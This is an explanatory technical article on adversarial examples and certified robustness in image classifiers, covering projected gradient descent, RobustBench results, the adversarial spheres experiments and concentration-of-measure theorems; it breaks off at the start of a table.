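# Adversarial robustness in high dimensions and the difficulty of certifying classifiers for safety-critical tasks

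## Adversarial examples and what a robustness claim says

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. *It Is All About Data*, a survey by Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), describes how noise that a person cannot see may make a network read a stop sign as a maximum-speed sign. A classifier is robust if such small changes do not cause it to make mistakes. Where a mistake could injure someone, an assessor would like a proof of robustness before the system goes into use. Such a proof needs an exact statement of what the system must do, and nobody has a complete one for photographs and sensor readings.

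Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples in neural networks in 2013, in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Ian Goodfellow and colleagues attributed them to the locally linear behaviour of networks, described a one-step attack and introduced the defence that most later work builds on. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, still judge networks to be far less robust than human vision.

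### Regions, errors and distances

A classifier is a function, f, that assigns an input one label from a fixed list. An image is represented as a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the input dimension. CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small colour pictures in ten classes such as horse, ship and truck, has images of 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the input dimension is 3,072. Images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, are usually given to the network at 224 by 224 pixels, so the input dimension is 150,528. Each image is a point in a space with that many coordinates, and the classifier divides the space into regions, one for each label. A slight change to the image moves the point slightly, and the label changes when the point crosses a border between regions.

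Whatever the classifier, the task determines the correct label c(x) of every input x and the data distribution μ, which gives the probability of meeting each kind of input. The error set E contains all inputs that the classifier gets wrong, those with f(x) ≠ c(x). The error rate μ(E) is the probability that an input drawn from μ lies in E. Ordinary testing estimates this rate by counting mistakes on a few thousand fresh images. The distance to the nearest error, d(E), is the average distance from a random input to the closest point in E, and counting mistakes does not estimate it.

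A classifier's error rate and the average distance from an input to the nearest error can both be small. For example, suppose errors are scratches on a square tabletop, one metre on each side. The scratches run across it in both directions at intervals of a centimetre, and each is a hundredth of a millimetre wide. They cover about 0.2% of the surface, so a grain of salt that falls at random almost never lands on one, but on average it lands less than 2 millimetres from one. If the same damaged area were gathered into one small square in a corner, the average distance would rise to about 70 centimetres, while the error rate would stay the same.

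### Norm balls

Measuring distance between images requires a norm. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each value. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any single value. A norm ball consists of all inputs within a fixed distance of a given input.

Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which programs rescale to run from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, the usual choice for CIFAR-10, therefore contains every image obtained by changing each value by at most 8 on the original scale. The usual radius for ImageNet is 4/255. These changes are faint, but with 17 options for each of 3,072 values, the CIFAR-10 ball contains roughly 10^3,780 different images.

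The choice of norm determines which perturbations a robustness claim covers. An attacker limited to an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5, another standard setting for CIFAR-10, can change one value by half its range, which the ℓ∞ ball does not allow. The ℓ∞ ball does allow a shift of all 3,072 values by 8 grey levels, but that is an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7, well outside the ℓ2 ball.

Errors on the tabletop had to run everywhere in thin threads to be close to every point, but in thousands of dimensions a single solid region of errors can be close to a typical image. Suppose that images consist of 3,072 independent random values between 0 and 1, and that a classifier errs on exactly the 0.1% with the highest average value. The average hardly varies from one image to the next, so these images are barely brighter than the rest, and adding about 4 grey levels to every value moves a typical image into the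 error set. With 150,528 values and the same error rate, about 0.6 of a grey level is enough. The ℓ2 distance to the nearest error is about 0.9 in both cases, while two random images are about 23 apart in the smaller space and 158 apart in the larger. These distances can be calculated only because the distribution of the noise is known.

### Three definitions of an adversarial example

Researchers do not all mean the same thing by an adversarial example. Write x for the original input and x′ for the changed one. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, set out three conditions found in the literature:

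- Error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The classifier is wrong about the changed input.
- Prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x). The classifier gives a different answer from before, right or wrong.
- Corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ c(x). The answer on the changed input differs from the correct label of the original.

If the classifier was right about x and the change was too small to alter the correct label, then f(x), c(x) and c(x′) are the same label and the three conditions are equivalent. This nearly holds for accurate classifiers and small changes, so many papers don't distinguish between the conditions.

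A perfect classifier has an empty error set, so it has no adversarial examples of the error-region kind. It still has the other two kinds wherever two classes border each other, because a step across the true border changes both the prediction and the correct label. The choice of definition also matters for benchmarks. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) asked people to label CIFAR-10 images that an attack had altered to fool the group's best network. From this small study, they estimate that the original label no longer fits roughly 10% of attacked images. In one case, a picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse. Benchmarks still score against the original label because it is the only one available, so they count a network as wrong even when it labels the altered image correctly. The error-region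 condition avoids this mistake but requires the correct label for inputs that no person has looked at.

### How an attack works

The standard attack is projected gradient descent. It requires the attacker to have the network's weights and be able to compute its loss, a number that rises as the network assigns less probability to the correct label.

1. Start from the image plus a small random change, δ, inside the norm ball.
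2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each of the 3,072 values, its sign shows whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss.
3. Move every value one small step, say 2/255, in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Wherever the total change to a value now exceeds 8/255, cut it back to 8/255. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from the second step, typically 10 to 50 times, and check whether the label is now wrong.

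With step size α, each round replaces δ with proj(δ + α · sign(∇L)). Goodfellow's 2014 method is equivalent to a single round.

Adversarial training runs such an attack on the training images during training and adjusts the weights so that the network labels the attacked versions correctly. Formally, it seeks the weights that minimise the largest loss any allowed change to an image can cause, averaged over the training data.

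### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from certificates

A network's true robust accuracy is the share of test images for which it correctly labels the image and everything else in the norm ball around it. Nobody can check all 10^3,780 images in the ball, so researchers run attacks and count the test images on which every attack fails. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, the result is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a better attack may succeed where the known ones did not.

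The bound falls as attacks get stronger. The common yardstick is AutoAttack, which combines four attacks: two refined versions of projected gradient descent, another gradient method, and Square Attack, which needs no access to the network's inner workings (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*). Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues give an example on 50 images in *RobustBench*, the software behind a public leaderboard of robust networks. One network scores 58% under plain projected gradient descent, 54% under the first component of AutoAttack and 52% after adding the second. An attack adapted to a network's design can lower the score further. On the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, such an attack reduced one network's score from 75.28% under AutoAttack to 73.10%, and the network lost first place. Another network dropped from 18.50% to 7.40%.

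Some defences merely hide the gradient that the attack follows, so Croce and colleagues generally admit to their benchmark only networks that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and run no optimisation while classifying. This restriction makes the robustness figures more trustworthy, but they are still not proofs.

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that the classifier's answer does not change within a stated region, even under attacks that nobody has invented yet. Methods for computing one either bound the network's outputs over the whole region or take a vote over many noisy copies of the input. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate at a stated radius. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, because an input may be safe even if the method was too weak to certify it.

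One small network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has a proven accuracy of 32.24% at radius 8/255 and an accuracy of 32.64% under attack. The gap is about 40 of the 10,000 test images, for which no proof of robustness or successful attack was found. The network labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

### The present results

In the table below, clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test images. The figures come from the two RobustBench listings, except those in the last row, which Wang and colleagues report from their own AutoAttack run.

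| Test and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best listed (WideResNet-94-16, by Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Undefended WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best listed (Swin-L) | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Undefended ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ViT-g/14, not on the leaderboard | 83.9% | 71.0% |

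An ordinary network that classifies 19 of 20 CIFAR-10 images correctly has a robust accuracy of zero, because changing each pixel value by at most 8 grey levels can make it misclassify any of them. Adversarial training has improved this considerably. The best-known early network trained this way, from 2018, has a robust accuracy of 44.04% on the same leaderboard.

The undefended networks in the table are old and modest, so robust networks appear to lose almost no accuracy by comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust networks with the best ordinary classifiers on record. The ten most robust trail by about 6 percentage points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 13 on ImageNet. Part of that gap reflects the robust networks' weaker architectures. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, robust networks as a whole lose about 8 points on either test.

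It is unclear how far scale alone will raise accuracy on attacked images. Wang and colleagues reached 71.0% by training a network of a billion parameters on more than a billion images, and they saw no sign of saturation as they scaled up. Bartoldson and colleagues, who fitted curves to many CIFAR-10 training runs, predict a plateau near 90%, close to their estimate of human performance on attacked images. They estimate that reaching it with 2024 methods would take 25,000 high-end processors about 3,000 years.

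### From a test set to a task

A robust accuracy figure holds only for one norm, one radius and one set of images. Under other conditions, a robust network can do worse than an ordinary one. Croce and colleagues added heavy artificial fog to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The undefended network labelled 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained networks labelled between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption, but someone approving a car for use in fog would want to know about this exception.

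Stability inside a ball also does not ensure that a classifier draws the borders between classes where people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet networks disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four networks used to make the images matched people about half the time, which is roughly what the design guarantees, because exactly one network in each pair can match a person's choice. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the images. They agreed with people on 67.3% of choices, while people agreed with one another on 81.3%.

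Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* that robustness should not be equated with accuracy under a particular attack protocol, because testers cannot always foresee the conditions of use. They propose instead a score for how closely a network's sensitivity follows the visible structure of an image, but this score offers no guarantee either.

Certificates remove the dependence on a particular attack, but certifying 10,000 test images proves robustness only within the norm balls around those images. If later images come from the same distribution, the result can be extended to them statistically. A claim about a task also requires knowing which inputs will occur in use and how often, which changes to them are harmless, and what the correct label is after each change. The designer of an artificial task, such as telling apart points on two concentric spheres,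 specifies all of this in advance. For photographs, we have only a sample with one label per picture. What must we know about the data to prove robustness for a task and not just for a test set?

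## Classifying two concentric spheres, where the data are known exactly

In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) used an artificial task, whose data are known exactly, to find out whether high-dimensional geometry alone could produce adversarial examples. They later revised the paper and renamed it *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. In their task, a classifier must tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on, one with radius 1 and the other with radius R = 1.3.

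A sphere in n dimensions, centered at the origin, is the set of points whose squared coordinates add up to the square of the radius. To generate an input, a program chooses one of the two spheres with equal probability, then picks a point uniformly at random on its surface. It picks the point by drawing n independent numbers from the standard normal distribution, dividing the resulting vector by its length and multiplying by the radius. Most of the experiments use n = 500.

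This recipe fully specifies the data distribution, and a point's distance from the center determines its correct label, so a perfect classifier only has to check whether that distance is above or below 1.15. Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, point out that this rule withstands any change smaller than 0.15. No classifier can withstand more, because a point halfway between the spheres could have been moved there from either one.

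### Errors next to almost every point

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units each. (A ReLU unit leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.) After training on 50 million random points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones, 10 million from each sphere.

The group adapted projected gradient descent to look for errors that random testing had missed. Their version rescales the point to its original length after every step, which returns it to its sphere, instead of cutting each change back to fit a norm ball. The correct label therefore can't change, so any misclassified point is an error. The attack finds a nearby error if it stops at the first such point, and one of the network's worst errors if it continues until it makes no more progress.

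Starting from random points, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18. Two random points on the inner sphere are typically √2 (about 1.41) apart, and even the closest pair among 10,000 is about 1.25 apart. So the network still had errors close to typical points, even though it had passed 20 million tests.

Several researchers had suggested that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, the thin part of input space that contains real data. Here the data manifold is the pair of spheres, and the errors lie on it. They are exactly as probable as any other point, so a filter for unusual inputs could not reject them. The gap between the spheres also contains errors, and these are closer still. On average, moving a point from the inner sphere 0.08 into the gap was enough for the network to assign it to the outer sphere. This is about half the distance that the perfect rule allows.

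Two-dimensional slices through the space show why random tests miss these errors. In a slice along two random directions, the network's boundary is nearly a circle midway between the spheres. In a slice through two of the worst errors, the network classifies the entire outer circle as part of the inner sphere. Such slices take up so little of the 500-dimensional space that a random point almost never lands near one.

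The effect requires many dimensions. With n = 2, a network trained on only 100 points made no errors on either circle. In the first version of the paper, the highest dimension at which the attack found no errors was about 60. The revised version reports no errors below n = 100.

### How wrong coefficients give right answers

The boundary of a ReLU network is too complicated to write down, so Gilmer and colleagues also studied a simpler "quadratic" network. It has one hidden layer, whose units square their inputs. Its output is

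w‖Wx‖² + b,

where the matrix W holds the weights of the hidden layer, and w and b are two more learned numbers. The sign of the output determines the label.

Any matrix amounts to a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation. The second rotation does not change the length of Wx, and the first turns each sphere into itself, so only the stretch factors s₁, …, sₙ affect the result. In the rotated coordinates z, the output is w Σ sᵢ²zᵢ² + b. It is zero, and the label changes, where

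Σ αᵢzᵢ² = 1, with αᵢ = −w sᵢ²/b.

This equation describes an ellipsoid that extends 1/√αᵢ from the centre along axis i. The network makes no errors if the whole ellipsoid lies between the spheres, which requires each of these lengths to be between 1 and R. Every coefficient αᵢ must therefore lie in [1/R², 1], or about 0.592 to 1. If a single coefficient is above 1, the ellipsoid cuts into the inner sphere, and the network misclassifies the part of that sphere outside the ellipsoid. A coefficient below 0.592 causes errors on the outer sphere in the same way.

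Testing random points rarely reveals a wrong coefficient. On the inner sphere the values zᵢ² add up to 1, so Σ αᵢzᵢ² is a weighted average of the coefficients. A random point spreads its length over all 500 directions, so the weighted average is close to the plain average. The classifier therefore labels nearly all random points correctly if the plain average lies comfortably between 0.592 and 1. An attacker can instead move a point along the sphere to put more weight on the directions with wrong coefficients.

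The error rate also follows from the coefficients. If u₁, …, uₙ are the normal numbers used to draw a point on the inner sphere, the classifier gets that point wrong when Σ (αᵢ − 1)uᵢ² > 0. This sum has many independent terms, so by the central limit theorem it is approximately normal, with mean m = Σ (αᵢ − 1) and variance s² = 2 Σ (αᵢ − 1)². The error rate is approximately Φ(m/s), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

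Suppose that half of the 500 coefficients are 0.5 and the other half are 1.1. All of them are wrong, but their average is 0.8. Then m = −100 and s ≈ 11.4, which gives an error rate of about 10^-18 on the inner sphere. The error rate on the outer sphere is similar. (The normal approximation is unreliable this far into the tail, and the true rates here are even lower.) Yet a typical point on the inner sphere is only about 0.36 from an error. An attacker can reach it by enlarging the 250 coordinates whose coefficients are 1.1 and shrinking the rest until the first group accounts for five-sixths of the squared length.

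Trained networks behaved similarly. When Gilmer and colleagues trained the quadratic network on a fixed set of a million points, it made no errors on 20 million random test points, although most of its coefficients were outside the interval. The text of the revised paper gives 325 such coefficients and an estimated error rate of 10^-20, but a caption gives 394 and 10^-11.

In another run, the network started with every coefficient correct, but after 1,000 training steps it had adversarial examples. Training minimises an average loss that rewards confidence as well as correctness, and this loss kept falling while the loss on the worst points rose quickly.

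A network can make very few errors even when it ignores half of its input dimensions. With 1,000 hidden units, the quadratic network responds to at most 1,000 directions, so on spheres in 2,000 dimensions at least 1,000 of its coefficients are zero. Its estimated error rates were still only 10^-21 on the inner sphere and 10^-9 on the outer one. An attacker can fool this kind of network by shrinking a point's components in the directions it uses and enlarging those in the directions it ignores. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes attacks of this kind that keep the points on the spheres.

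### A bound for every classifier

The ellipsoid explains the errors of one kind of network, but Gilmer and colleagues also proved a bound that holds for any classifier. Here E is the set of errors on the inner sphere, and μ(E) is the fraction of that sphere it covers. The upper bound on d(E), the average distance to the nearest error, depends only on μ(E) and n.

The proof first finds the shape that puts an error set E of a given size furthest from other points. That shape is a cap, the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut. By the isoperimetric inequality for the sphere (Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman, 1977), a cap grows less than any other set of the same size when each is expanded to include everything within a distance ε of it. The quantity d(E) is the integral, over all ε, of the fraction of the sphere that the expanded set has not reached. A cap leaves the largest fraction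 unreached at every ε, so it has the largest d(E).

To find how far away a cap is, we place its pole on the first axis, so that it contains the points with x₁ > a/√n for some number a. Because the squares of the n coordinates sum to 1 and no direction is special, each coordinate has variance exactly 1/n. For large n its distribution is almost normal. The cap therefore covers a fraction 1 − Φ(a) of the sphere, and a = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E)).

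Almost all points have a first coordinate within a few multiples of 1/√n of zero, which means that they lie close to the equator. The edge of the cap is only a/√n above the equator. Near the equator the surface runs nearly parallel to the first axis, so the straight-line distance from a point to the cap is almost equal to the difference in height, a/√n − x₁. Averaging over x₁, which is zero on average, gives

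d(E) ≲ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E)) / √n.

Points already inside the cap have a distance of zero, and at an error rate of 1% they change the result by only about 0.2%. An appendix to the paper multiplies the distance by √2, which is correct for the full distance from the equator to the pole but not for the short distance to the edge of a cap. The group's simulation with a million random points matches the formula without this factor.

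The table shows the largest possible average distance for three error rates. The two larger dimensions match those of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, but the data are still points on a sphere of radius 1.

| Error rate | n = 500 | n = 3,072 | n = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 | 0.042 | 0.006 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17 | 0.067 | 0.010 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.21 | 0.086 | 0.012 |

The distance between two random points is about 1.41 in all three columns. With 150,528 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is more than 200 times closer to a typical point than another random point is, however the classifier works. The brightest 0.1% of the random-noise images described earlier are close to the rest for the same reason, because a flat boundary separates them too.

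Mathematicians call this property concentration of measure: almost all the probability lies close to any set that is not too small. With n = 150,528, a cap that covers 1% of the sphere needs to expand by only 0.012 to cover 99%. The monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the theorem as a statement about measure concentration, not about any particular network architecture.

Reducing the error rate raises the limit on the average distance very slowly. With n = 500, raising the limit from 0.10 to 0.21 requires cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. With n = 150,528, an average distance of 0.15 would require an error rate of around 10^-740, which no random test could distinguish from zero.

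### How close trained networks come to the bound

The theorem gives the best case, and a real classifier could do much worse. Its errors might be scattered in small patches all over the sphere, which would put them far closer to typical points than a cap would be. Gilmer and colleagues checked this with n = 500 on three architectures: the quadratic network, the small ReLU network and a ReLU network with eight layers and over 29 million parameters. They trained each with five different amounts of data, from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. At several stages of training, they estimated the error rate on the inner sphere from 100,000 random points and the distance to the nearest error by running the attack from 100 points.

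All three architectures came close to the bound. A few models appeared to exceed it slightly, because both measurements are noisy and the attack doesn't always find the closest error. So rearranging these models' errors would hardly have helped, and the only way to move errors further from typical points was to make fewer of them. Gilmer and colleagues conclude from the theorem that explaining why models are vulnerable comes down to explaining why they make any errors at all.

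This comparison includes only models that made enough errors for 100,000 test points to reveal them, which excludes the ReLU network that passed 20 million tests. If that network's error rate on the inner sphere was 1 in 10 million, the bound allows an average distance of about 0.23, but the attack found errors at 0.18. A cap at 0.18 would cover about 3 points in 100,000, and the test would have found roughly 300 errors on the inner sphere. The network's errors were therefore somewhat closer to typical points than its error rate required.

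### Classifiers without nearby errors

The spheres theorem applies only to classifiers with an error rate above zero. The rule that compares the length with 1.15 is optimal and makes no errors, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues misread the result when they summarise it as showing that adversarial examples exist even for an optimal classifier. The practical question is whether a learning method can find a classifier that makes no errors.

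Gilmer and colleagues trained the quadratic network on fresh random points throughout, with n = 500 and 1,000 hidden units, and all 500 coefficients ended up inside the interval. Because the interval condition covers every point on both spheres, checking these 500 numbers proves that the network has no errors. No such check was available for the ReLU network, even though it also had an unlimited supply of training points.

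A suitable assumption can take the place of a lot of data. In *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, Bekasov and Murray (2018) fitted a logistic regression to the squared coordinates, which also gives an ellipsoidal decision boundary. With a large training set, the model had no adversarial examples. With 1,000 training points, its error rate on fresh data was below 10^-5, but an attack found points that it misclassified with more than 99% confidence. Penalising large weights, a standard remedy for overfitting, did not help.

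Bekasov and Murray then averaged the predictions of 1,000 sets of weights that fitted the training data, which still consisted of 1,000 points. They drew these sets under the assumption that all weights lie close to some common value. At the worst point the attack found, the averaged model gave the wrong label a probability of only 34%, so it still classified the point correctly. The assumption holds because a sphere looks the same in every direction, and they say their knowledge of the problem led them to try it.

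A third approach uses the distances between points. In *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018) begin with a simpler goal than classification, which is to find any numerical feature that varies across the data but hardly changes when a point moves slightly. They draw a graph in which each data point is a node and an edge joins every pair closer than a threshold T. They then assign each node i a number vᵢ to minimise the sum of (vᵢ − vⱼ)² over all edges, subject to Σ vᵢ = 0 and Σ vᵢ² = 1. Minimising the sum gives joined points similar numbers, and the two conditions prevent all the numbers from being the same.

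The solution is the second eigenvector of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records which nodes are connected, and the minimum is the second eigenvalue, λ₂. If every point moves by at most ε, the list of numbers changes by at most

2√2 · √((λ₂⁺ − λ₂⁻) / (λ₃⁻ − λ₂⁻)),

apart from a possible reversal of all signs. The plus and minus mark eigenvalues of the graphs with thresholds T + 2ε and T − 2ε. The feature is therefore robust if λ₂ barely depends on the exact threshold and is well separated from the third eigenvalue, λ₃.

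In high dimensions, almost all pairs of points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, pairs with one point on each sphere about 1.64, and pairs on the outer sphere about 1.84. A nearest-neighbour classifier fails here because points on the outer sphere are closer to the inner sphere's points than to one another. Garg and colleagues set ε = (R − 1)/8, which is 0.0375 for these radii, and T = √2 + 2ε, or about 1.49. In the resulting graph, all the inner points are connected to one another and the outer points have no connections.

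A new point joins the inner group if it lies on the inner sphere and otherwise connects to no other point. Moving it by up to ε changes none of its connections. Features built from several eigenvectors then take one value on the inner sphere and another on the outer sphere, so any simple classifier can separate the two. With N training points from each sphere, the method succeeds with probability at least 1 − N²e^(−Ω(n)), where Ω(n) grows at least in proportion to n. Even when it succeeds, it may fail on a fraction Ne^(−Ω(n)) of points.

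These exceptions make the result consistent with the bound. An error rate that falls exponentially with n makes Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E)) grow in proportion to √n, which cancels the √n in the denominator, so the errors can stay at a fixed distance. High dimension helps this classifier because it makes the distances more uniform. The guarantee is weak at n = 500, because more than one in ten pairs of inner points are further apart than the proof's limit of √2 + ε. With 1,000 training points from each sphere, all the distances are likely to meet the proof's conditions only once n reaches roughly 10,000.

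Garg and colleagues also tried the method on 11,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A linear classifier using 20 spectral features outperformed a small adversarially trained network on larger perturbations. However, they designed those perturbations to fool the network, because computing gradients through the eigenvectors took too much computation. They acknowledge that a stronger attack might make the linear classifier perform worse.

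Głuch and Urbanke's method does not rely on the shape of the spheres. It divides the input space at random into small cells and gives every point in a cell the label that an existing accurate classifier most often gives to data there. On the spheres, the radius it can guarantee shrinks in proportion to 1/n, much faster than the bound's 1/√n. This radius is also far below the 0.15 that the perfect rule achieves.

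### The part played by exact knowledge

Most of these results depended on facts about the data that nobody has for photographs. The attack could stay on the data manifold because a single equation describes each sphere, and the true label of every point it found was known. The formula for the quadratic network could give error rates far too small for any test to measure only because the coordinates come from normal random numbers. Garg and colleagues derived their threshold from the two radii. The theorem required the data to be spread evenly over the sphere, so that the isoperimetric inequality, which concerns area, could be applied to the error rate, which is a probability.

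The task could also mislead because its two classes differ only in their distance from the centre. Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, studied a version with 100 dimensions and radii of 1 and 1.11. Networks trained on few points misclassified every training point once it was moved straight outwards or inwards onto the other sphere. The errors arise because doubling the input to a ReLU network without bias terms (the constants that each layer adds) also doubles the output, so the sign and therefore the label stay the same. Such a network cannot separate two points on the same line outwards from the centre. A larger bias in the output layer, or more training data, eliminated the errors. Bachmann and colleagues conclude that the effect does not carry over directly to other datasets.

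Their finding concerns how networks learn, so it does not weaken the theorem, which holds for any classifier. But the theorem does not carry over directly to natural images. Gilmer and colleagues did not claim that it does, and in their comparison with MNIST they constructed an error set of the same size that lay much further from typical images than any such bound would suggest. *From Approximation to Emergence* also says that the spheres result probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself. Still, the proof uses the sphere's shape mainly to show that every set of moderate size grows quickly when expanded, and many other high-dimensional distributions have that property too.

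## Theorems that make adversarial examples unavoidable, and the data they assume

The spheres bound depends on how fast sets grow when expanded, and the concentration function measures this for any distribution μ and any distance. Take a set A that holds at least half of the probability, and let A_ε contain every point within a distance ε of A. The concentration function is the largest probability that A_ε can miss, whichever half we start with:

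α(ε) = sup {1 − μ(A_ε) : μ(A) ≥ 1/2}.

In a concentrated distribution, α(ε) is close to zero even when ε is much smaller than the distance between two random points. For example, suppose an input consists of n independent standard normal values. Of all the regions that contain half the probability, the one that gains least when expanded by ε is everything on one side of a flat cut through the centre, so α(ε) = 1 − Φ(ε). At ε = 3, α(ε) is only 0.13%, while two random points are about 78 apart if n = 3,072.

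### Classifiers that make some errors

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, proved that a classifier with a moderate error rate on concentrated data has errors close to almost every input. The result assumes that the error rate μ(E) is greater than α(ε₁), where α is the concentration function. They use the error-region definition, under which a changed input counts as an adversarial example only if the classifier is wrong about it.

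1. Assume, for contradiction, that at most half of the probability lies within ε₁ of the error set E. The points further away then form a set S that holds at least half.
2. All but α(ε₁) of the probability lies within ε₁ of S. Since E holds more than α(ε₁), some error lies within ε₁ of a point in S, which contradicts the choice of S. So more than half of the probability lies within ε₁ of an error.
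3. This expanded error set is now large enough for the concentration function to apply directly. Expanding it by a further ε₂ reaches all but α(ε₂) of the inputs.

The argument works wherever an upper bound on α is known, even if the shape that grows most slowly is not. Many high-dimensional distributions, including data spread evenly over a sphere or cube, satisfy α(ε) ≤ k₁e^(−k₂ε²n) for constants k₁ and k₂ when distances are scaled so that typical inputs have a fixed size. For a fixed error rate, the change an attacker needs then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

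A similar bound holds for any inputs whose values are independent, if we measure distance by the number of values that differ. For inputs with 150,528 values and a classifier with an error rate of 1%, changing about 1,180 values, or 0.8%, is enough to reach an error from 99% of inputs. Photographs don't meet the independence assumption, because neighbouring pixels depend strongly on each other.

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) restate the theorem using h(a, ε), the smallest probability that a set of probability at least a can have after expansion by ε. By this definition, if a classifier has error rate a, at least a fraction h(a, ε) of inputs lie within ε of an error. The only difficulty is finding h for a particular distribution. They caution that the assumptions behind the impossibility results may not hold for real data.

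Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, starts from a condition on each class separately. A class with distribution μ must satisfy Talagrand's transport inequality: for every other distribution ν,

W₂(ν, μ) ≤ σ√(2 KL(ν‖μ)).

The left side is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability must move to turn μ into ν. KL is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and σ acts as the noise level within the class. Let ν be the class restricted to the inputs that the classifier gets wrong. If these make up a fraction e of the class, then KL(ν‖μ) = ln(1/e), so moving every input in the class to an error takes a root-mean-square distance of at most σ√(2 ln(1/e)). At an error rate of 1%, this is about 3σ. Dohmatob shows that beyond this distance, accuracy under attack falls at least as fast as a Gaussian curve.

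The inequality holds for normal distributions, for data spread evenly over a sphere, and for smooth transformations of either. Dohmatob's theorem therefore includes the spheres bound as a special case, apart from constants. Like the theorem of Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, it does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors.

### Classifiers that make no errors

Two other theorems apply even to perfect classifiers, because they count any change of label as a success for the attacker. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that a generator produces every image from d independent standard normal numbers, as many image-generating networks do. The generator must be smooth, meaning that moving those numbers by a distance t moves the image by at most Lt, for some constant L.

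A classifier of images also divides the space of the generator's inputs into regions, and in that space the data are normal. If no class holds more than half of the probability, the label changes within a distance η for at least a fraction

1 − √(π/2) · e^(−η²/(2L²))

of images. At η = 2L this is 83%. If we scale the images so that their typical length is √d, a distance of 2L is small whenever L is much smaller than √d. The most robust classifiers are those whose boundaries are flat in the space of the generator's inputs, although the same boundaries may be very curved in the space of images. Two classifiers that rarely disagree also share most of these adversarial examples, which may help to explain why an attack on one network often fools another.

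The result also applies to people, since a person who labels images is a classifier. If natural images came from a smooth generator with many inputs, small changes would alter the label that a person gives to most of them. Fawzi and colleagues therefore conclude that if human vision is robust, no such generator can describe natural images.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, describe each class by a probability density on the unit cube, the set of all images with n values between 0 and 1. They make no assumption about how the images arise. U is the highest density of one class, and it equals 1 when the class fills the cube evenly. Any classifier is allowed if it assigns at most half of the cube's volume to this class.

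The other labels then occupy at least half of the cube. Expanding their region by an ℓ2 distance ε leaves out at most e^(−πε²)/(2πε) of the volume, and a region can hold no more probability than its volume times U. So a random member of the class is either misclassified or within ε of a different label with probability at least

1 − U · e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

(The published theorem has 2π in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues identify this as a misprint, and the proof gives π.)

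To compare images of different sizes, we can write ε² = nγ, where γ is the mean squared change per value. For n = 150,528 and γ = 10⁻⁵, ε is about 1.23 and the typical change per value is 0.8 of a grey level. If U = 1, at least 99.9% of the class is at risk. For n = 3,072 and the same γ and U, the formula guarantees only that about 18% of the class is at risk.

### What happens when the density has a high peak

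A class with U = 1 fills the cube and overlaps every other class, so an accurate classifier requires larger values of U. If ten classes divide the cube equally, each has U = 10, and with 1,000 classes each has U = 1,000. The table shows the share of a class that is guaranteed to be at risk when n = 150,528.

| Peak density U | Typical change of 0.8 grey levels (γ = 10⁻⁵) | Typical change of 1.1 grey levels (γ = 2 × 10⁻⁵) |
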